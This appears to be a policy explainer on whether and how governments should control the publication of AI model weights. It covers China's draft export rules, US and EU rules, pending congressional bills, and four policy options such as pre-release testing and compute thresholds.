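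Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, as Ding and Anderson reported in November. The draft rules may have influenced that decision, since a large Qwen model would easily meet the size test. But Alibaba kept some of its most advanced models on its own cloud before October, and it earns more from a model that customers can't run elsewhere. If it publishes the weights once the final rules are out, legal uncertainty will seem the more likely explanation.

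Some developers have published versions of their models with weaker hacking capabilities instead of withholding the models entirely. Charles Li, chief analyst at TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards such capabilities as strategic assets. A developer that publishes a weakened version can still supply the full model to its own government.

The draft may also have encouraged developers to release weights sooner. ChinaTalk points out that they have an incentive to publish large models before the final rules take effect, because anything already public is exempt. A government that announces a control months in advance can therefore lose some of the weights it wanted to keep.

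### The American rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule on exports of model weights. According to an earlier draft, described in Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know*, officials thought models trained with 10²⁶ operations would make it much easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, and would also have advanced military and intelligence uses. They therefore wanted only selected foreign organisations and countries to have the weights of the best American models.

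The rule also limited exports of the chips needed to train such models, since a country that couldn't get the weights might otherwise build its own. Most of America's close allies faced few restrictions. Countries such as China and Russia could get neither the best chips nor the weights, and most others needed permission.

The final rule applied only to closed weights. A company could publish a model of any size without a licence, because officials judged that the benefits of published models outweighed the risks for the time being. No published model was then close to the threshold. Meta's largest Llama model had used a little under 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one.

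China's draft uses the same compute threshold but requires developers to file before publishing weights. The American rule let companies decide for themselves whether to publish. It would have prevented OpenAI from sending the weights of a powerful closed model to a customer in Russia, but not from posting them on Hugging Face. In practice, the rule relied on OpenAI having commercial reasons to keep its best weights private.

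The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would burden American companies and offend the many countries that faced new restrictions. The same day, it issued guidance on Huawei's AI chips, the use of American chips to train Chinese models, and chip smuggling. It promised a replacement rule, but no general control on exporting weights appears to have followed. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan instead encouraged companies to publish open-weight models, partly so that other countries would build on American ones.

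If the United States required a licence to publish weights, someone would probably challenge the requirement under the constitutional right to free speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that this right covers computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument is weaker for weights because nobody can read them, but no court appears to have decided the question.

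That case was about encryption software, whose export the United States had tried to control. In 1991 an American programmer, Philip Zimmermann, released an encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad. The government investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him, by which time people all over the world were using PGP. The government relaxed its controls on encryption in 2000.

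### The order restricting Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Fable 5, Shivam reports. Ten days later, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen government centre 深圳市商务发展促进中心, described the action as a ban on foreign parties using two AI models. The department had revoked its export-control order on Anthropic's models by 6 July, less than four weeks after issuing the directive, according to the centre.

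Such an order can take effect much faster than a general rule, and it can apply to hosted access, which China's draft does not cover. Anthropic could comply by changing who was allowed to use its service, and could reverse the change just as quickly. If it had published Fable 5's weights on 11 June, the order would have been almost useless a day later.

The restriction depends on how well the company checks its customers. Anthropic says Chinese companies had already got around its refusal to sell Claude in China, and an order barring foreigners would give many more people a reason to try. Stricter checks would help but would also inconvenience legitimate users at home.

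Ordering a developer to cut off foreign users also hurts the government diplomatically. A foreign hospital or ministry that loses access to a model without warning has a good reason to choose an open-weight one next time, even if the closed model was better. After one such order, customers abroad have to consider the risk of another.

### Could the Defense Production Act force a company to hand over weights?

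Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry towards national defence. No court appears to have decided how the act applies to AI models.

In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act that required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report to the government, including on how they protected the weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

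The Act also lets the government require a company to fill government orders before those of other customers. If computing power ran short, the government could probably use this power to get priority access to Claude or ChatGPT. An order for the weights would be harder to justify, because the regulations let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. The developer of a closed model could argue that it sells access to the model and has never sold the weights.

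Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons raised a similar question. According to Dario Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make the company drop its limits on those uses. Anthropic could have argued that a Claude without the limits was a product it didn't offer. The Pentagon could have replied that Anthropic was able to make one, because it already supplied Claude Gov, which refuses fewer requests.

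The Act probably would not let a president forbid a company from publishing its weights. Congress designed it to get things produced, and a ban on publication has little to do with production. The original version also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to expire in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike without authority from Congress. Taking a company's weights would therefore probably require a new law, and the government would probably have to pay for them.

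### Should a state own the laboratory?

A state could nationalise a company's weights without taking the rest of the company, but it would gain little. It would own one model that others might match within months, and would still need chips to run the model and people to improve it. The company would also keep its copy unless the state made it delete the files. Most arguments for nationalisation are therefore about taking over the whole laboratory.

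Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known of these arguments in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to take charge of the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028, because he thought private companies couldn't protect their weights from Chinese spies and couldn't be trusted with such powerful technology. He thought the government could do this without formally nationalising the companies, perhaps by working with them as it does with large defence contractors.

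The security argument is serious, because even Anthropic doesn't claim it could keep out the most capable governments. A state that owned the laboratory could also delay a dangerous model without worrying that the company would run out of money. If a model could help design weapons, many people would prefer an elected government to decide who uses it.

A government can help a company with security without owning it. Ownership would also remove one of the few checks on how a government uses AI. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was a separate company with its own lawyers and other customers. A state laboratory's managers would work for the government, and outsiders might never learn what officials had asked for. The case for nationalisation therefore depends heavily on how well courts and elected representatives can supervise secret programmes.

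A state also can't nationalise a company's staff. Researchers who dislike government pay, travel restrictions or military work can leave, and they take much of their knowledge with them. Foreign researchers might not get security clearance. If the best people moved to companies in other countries, the takeover would spread the capability that the state was trying to contain.

The United States has tried state ownership of a dangerous technology before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government owned all the country's nuclear fuel and most of the plants that made it, and kept the research secret. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, with help from spies who had worked on the wartime American project. Weights are easier to steal in one respect, since a thief who copies them doesn't have to build anything like a uranium plant. But nuclear secrecy had to last decades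 to be useful, while even a few months of secrecy can matter for a new model.

A government can get some of the same control by taking a special share in a company. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the US government received a "golden share" that lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A similar share in an AI company could let a government stop the company from publishing its weights or being sold to foreigners. The researchers would keep the same employer, and taxpayers wouldn't have to buy the business. But the weights would still be on the company's machines, so the veto wouldn't protect them from theft.

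## What rules should govern the publication of capable models?

As of December 2026, a developer in the European Union or the United States doesn't need government approval to publish a model's weights. The EU makes developers of the largest models assess and reduce the risks themselves, while the US federal government mostly leaves the decision to the company. Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would give the government far more power over models that companies host than over copies people have already downloaded.

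### What the EU asks of open models

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Every developer that offers one in the EU must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most must also write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, and developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The Act exempts developers of open models from the documentation and representative requirements if they publish the weights and design under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model.

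Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model doesn't qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions if its licence forbids commercial use or makes large users ask for separate permission. DeepSeek's R1 should qualify because it has an MIT licence, but Meta's Llama models don't, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission to use them.

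The exemption ends at models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By the same rule of thumb as for China's threshold, Kimi K3 would have crossed that line after

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens

That is 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than the Apertus team used for a far smaller model, so K3 is very probably above the line. The larger Apertus model, at about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, is below it.

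Above the threshold, developers of open and closed models have the same basic duties. They must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The developer runs these tests, but the Commission can demand access to the model and run its own. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

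The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order would work well for a hosted model but not for copies people have already downloaded.

The Act does little about people who alter a published model. Under the guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model normally takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

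The EU's rules apply to foreign developers, since posting weights for Europeans to download counts as offering a model there. Collecting a fine from a Chinese company with no European assets would be harder. A developer can also try to avoid the rules by excluding Europeans in its licence, as Meta did with Llama 4. In that case, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU may have to take on the developer's duties.

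### From monitoring to an exemption in the United States

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open-weight models yet, according to The Decoder's *U.S. government advised not to restrict open-source AI models for now*. The agency looked at models with at least 10 billion weights that could seriously endanger the public, and found too little evidence to justify restrictions. It wanted the government to keep collecting and assessing evidence, and to be able to restrict weights quickly if that evidence changed.

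That was reasonable advice in 2024, but it works only if somebody does the monitoring. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. On 4 August, White House officials told leading American companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models from their Chinese rivals, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The newspaper's unnamed sources described the decision as sparing open-weight models generally. The administration had not published the framework and might never do so.

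There is a practical case for the exemption. A voluntary programme can't make Moonshot hand over an unreleased model. Once Moonshot publishes the weights, the government can download them and run its own tests, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then a bad result can't stop the release. The programme could at least invite American developers to submit open-weight models while they can still decide not to publish them.

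Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. That is a fair objection to a law that lists particular tests, but a less convincing one to a law that requires testing and lets an agency update the tests.

California already requires developers to publish a report when they release a new model, open or closed, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law doesn't let officials block the release.

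### What could the bills do about existing copies?

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Power over copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Passed a House subcommittee on 1 September | None; the government would publish information about foreign models |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee, with one sponsor rewriting it | Might reach hosts that work with the developer, but probably not independent holders |
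| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced on 23 July, with no later vote apparent | Could reach very large commercial hosts, but not private copies |

Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so the next versions may be quite different.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act is mainly a plan to promote American models. According to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), the Commerce Department would identify what discourages people from using American open models and assess the risks of models from hostile countries. It would then publish a comparison of their cost, ability and popularity. Only models developed by Americans would qualify for support.

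Better information could be useful, because American companies already depend heavily on Chinese weights. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites a congressional report's finding that 60 per cent of American token requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The report recommends building up American open-weight models, though Uren finds its account of the security risks vague. In the report, DoorDash, a delivery company, says it treats a model's outputs as untrusted and accepts only secure file formats. A small business is less likely to have staff who know how to do that.

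The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is much more ambitious. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lists releasing weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment. A company that had hosted a model for months might therefore have to publish a report on the model's risks by the time it released the weights. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed private body to judge whether they were adequately controlling catastrophic risks.

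Under a bill described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require new findings.

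Such an order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew about the order and acted with them. A cloud company that hosts a model under an agreement with the developer might therefore have to stop hosting it. Someone who downloaded the files a year earlier and runs them alone probably wouldn't count as acting with the developer. The order would normally cover fine-tuned versions of the model too.

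The bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a bigger gap. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached it by late October, so the bill would miss the open-weight models that worry Congress most. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years.

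In September, the bill's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a November hearing and a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By the start of December, his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking the bill and might go ahead without him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would let states keep their own stricter laws.

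The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to cut off users, slow a model down or shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps after a serious incident, and a company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

The bill covers a company only if it runs a model, offers it through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would not cover a developer that published its weights and hosted nothing, a university, or a person at home. A large cloud company could be covered for a model somebody else developed. Homeland Security would update the definitions each year, taking into account how developers make their weights available, but new definitions wouldn't enable anyone to shut off a model on a stranger's computer.

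Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, has argued for it mainly by citing incidents with closed models, including the break-in at Hugging Face, so it is unfair to judge the bill as an attempt to control published weights. But a government could come to rely on a power that works only while a model remains closed.

### The letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot announced K3, a group of companies published an open letter against restricting open models. The first 25 signatories did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. An August copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270 companies and organisations, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

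The signatories want start-ups, hospitals and factories to be able to use a cheap specialised model for most work and pay for a frontier model only when they need one. They argue that public weights give customers more control and create competition among model developers, chip makers, cloud companies and application developers. They say security defenders need models about as capable as the attackers' models. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since outsiders may not notice when one has gone wrong.

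They admit that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. They propose testing models and basing protections on "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense for a hosted model, which the host can change after the first harm appears, but it is a poor rule for published weights, because thousands of people may hold copies by then.

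Dario Amodei answered for Anthropic on 27 July, writing that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. That danger exists whether or not the government publishes the model. The worst case might be a model that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services.

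He also worries that people will use capable models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. But he doesn't think stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would help, because the people planning such attacks are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He proposes three measures instead:

- keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and stop smuggling
- crack down on large-scale distillation
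- require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

Only the third is really a rule about publication, and it is where Amodei disagrees most with the signatories. They expect openness to help defenders and make models safer. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, and wants tests to settle the question for each model. The two sides agree more than the argument in the press suggested. Both oppose a general ban, want narrow measures against unlawful distillation, and favour testing. But the signatories don't propose letting anyone other than the developer stop a release.

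Both sides have financial reasons for their positions. Nvidia sells chips to hosts, and Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. Many of the signatories also want Anthropic and OpenAI to have less market power, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Anthropic sells a closed model, and Anthropic's first two measures would mainly hurt Chinese competitors. A large company that already tests its models can absorb the cost of the third measure more easily than a new company can.

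The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. Anthropic could do that without contradicting Amodei, since a restriction can fall short of a ban. Lobbying by OpenAI is harder to reconcile with the letter, which it had signed.

### Four possible rules

| Policy | Who tests the model | What blocks publication | How it reaches foreign publishers |
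|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | The developer, if it chooses | Nothing beyond ordinary law | It doesn't try to |
| Testing before publication | A government institute or an approved private body | A dangerous result after testers remove the safeguards | Large hosts refuse untested models; governments agree on common tests |
| Graded or delayed release | The developer first, then outsiders at each stage | Serious misuse or a failed test at an earlier stage | The same way, but a foreign company can publish first |
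| Prohibition above a threshold | Nobody, if the threshold is computing power | Crossing the threshold | Bans on hosting, selling or using particular models |

### No special rule

A government could treat open and closed models alike and punish people who misuse either. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees more danger in government restrictions than in open models. It argues that regulators should not favour one way of selling AI over another, and that open models make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information.

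A company that publishes a model gains customers and goodwill, but other people bear most of the harm if attackers use it, and nobody can reverse the decision to publish. Fines or lawsuits after an attack would give the company a reason to be careful, but it would be hard to prove that a particular attacker needed that model.

Supporters can answer that a new model usually adds little risk, so governments would do better to work on defences that protect against every model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. That argument fails for the first open-weight model with a much more dangerous ability, because there may be no defence ready.

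### Testing before publication

A tester would need to attack the model as OpenAI attacked gpt-oss, with its refusals removed and after further training on dangerous tasks.

The tester could be a government body such as CAISI or Britain's AISI, or a licensed private one, as in the FRONTIER Act. The Straits Times reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has proposed something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body through which American brokers regulate themselves. His plan would give AI companies a significant say in safety reviews. Their involvement could add technical knowledge that governments lack, but companies that sell closed models shouldn't be able to outvote everyone else on whether a competitor may publish an open one.

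The rule also needs a fixed baseline. Suppose beginners with ordinary internet access succeed at 10 per cent of a set of harmless laboratory tasks, and each new model raises that rate by 4 percentage points. If regulators block only models that raise the rate by more than 5 points over the previous model, every model passes, and after five releases beginners succeed at 30 per cent of the tasks. If regulators instead block any model that raises the rate more than 10 points above the original 10 per cent, they block the third model, which would bring it to 22 per cent.

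The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk partly reflects this. It excludes information that people can already get from a source other than a similar AI model, so a developer couldn't rely on the exclusion just because an earlier model had given the same answers.

Regulators also have to decide what to do with an unclear result. Suppose 50 beginners try one task with a new model and 50 try it without, and 20 per cent of the first group succeed compared with 10 per cent of the second. The margin of error on that difference, at the usual 95 per cent level, is about

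1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50 + 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points, so the apparent gain of 10 points could easily be chance. With 500 people in each group, the margin would be about 4 points. If the government has to prove that a model is dangerous, the smaller trial lets the developer publish. If the developer has to prove that the model is safe enough, it has to wait for the larger one. For most models the first rule seems fair. For one that already does unusually well on dangerous biology questions, the second seems better, because a few months' delay costs much less than a mistake nobody can undo.

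Testing could also drive publication abroad. A strict American test would bind Meta but not a Chinese company that posts its files on a Chinese site, so users might end up with fewer American models and just as many untested ones. A government can reduce this problem by exempting less capable models, as Amodei suggests, and by telling large cloud companies not to host capable models that haven't passed. Few people can run a model of K3's size without a large cloud company, and Chinese developers want foreign customers, so many of these developers would have a reason to submit their models for testing.

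That still leaves criminals and foreign states that download the files and run them on their own machines. Only an agreement between governments could deal with them. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it would also be a victim. China's draft export controls would make developers file before publishing the weights of some large models, so Beijing could add a safety test to that procedure. Of the four policies, mandatory testing looks best for the few models that would give the public a dangerous new ability, but without China it would offer much weaker protection than its supporters want.

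### Graded or delayed release

A developer can first offer a model only on its own service, then let outside researchers test and fine-tune it there, and publish the weights only if nothing has gone badly wrong. It should not send copies to approved users in the early stages, because one of them may leak the files, as happened with LLaMA. Moonshot hosted K3 for 11 days before publishing it, which is probably too short a time to learn much about misuse.

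The right delay depends on the danger. A few months would give companies time to fix many of the software flaws a model can find, but developing a vaccine can take far longer. For biological dangers, a developer would do better to remove the dangerous knowledge or withhold the weights until it has good evidence that they are safe.

A long delay can also make a release nearly useless, because the capability lag is only a few months. The Manhattan Institute's proposal for scheduled releases would have to account for that lag if the American models released under it are to compete with Chinese ones.

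Foreign companies could take advantage of a fixed delay by publishing first. Regulators could respond by ending the delay as soon as an equally capable model is available for download, so that the delayed company would lose some time but not the whole value of its release. But the least cautious publisher in the world would then determine how soon everyone else could publish, so this arrangement suits dangers that defenders can prepare for quickly.

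### Prohibition above a threshold

A government could ban anyone from publishing a model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers would know in advance whether the rule applied, and officials wouldn't have to rely on tests that can miss dangerous abilities. In the United States, someone would probably challenge the ban as a restriction on free speech.

Computing power is a rough measure of danger, and a sensible threshold is hard to find. A ban on publishing models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would have covered Meta's largest Llama model, which took almost four times as many and has been public since 2024. A threshold of 10²⁶ would not have covered any Chinese model released by late October. Distillation makes the problem worse because it takes much less computing power.

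Supporters could reply that the limit should depend on what a model can do. That would be more sensible, but somebody would have to test each model to apply the limit, so the policy would amount to mandatory testing with a strict pass mark.

A ban on publication also can't stop foreign companies from publishing, so governments may try to restrict the use of their models instead. The White House preferred bans on particular Chinese models to a ban on all of them, according to The Decoder's account of the New York Times report. A targeted ban could keep a suspect model out of government offices and power companies, where a hidden backdoor would matter most. But it would do little to stop attackers, who could keep using the same files, and American businesses that had chosen the model for its price would have to replace it. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese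 ones, according to the congressional report that Uren describes.
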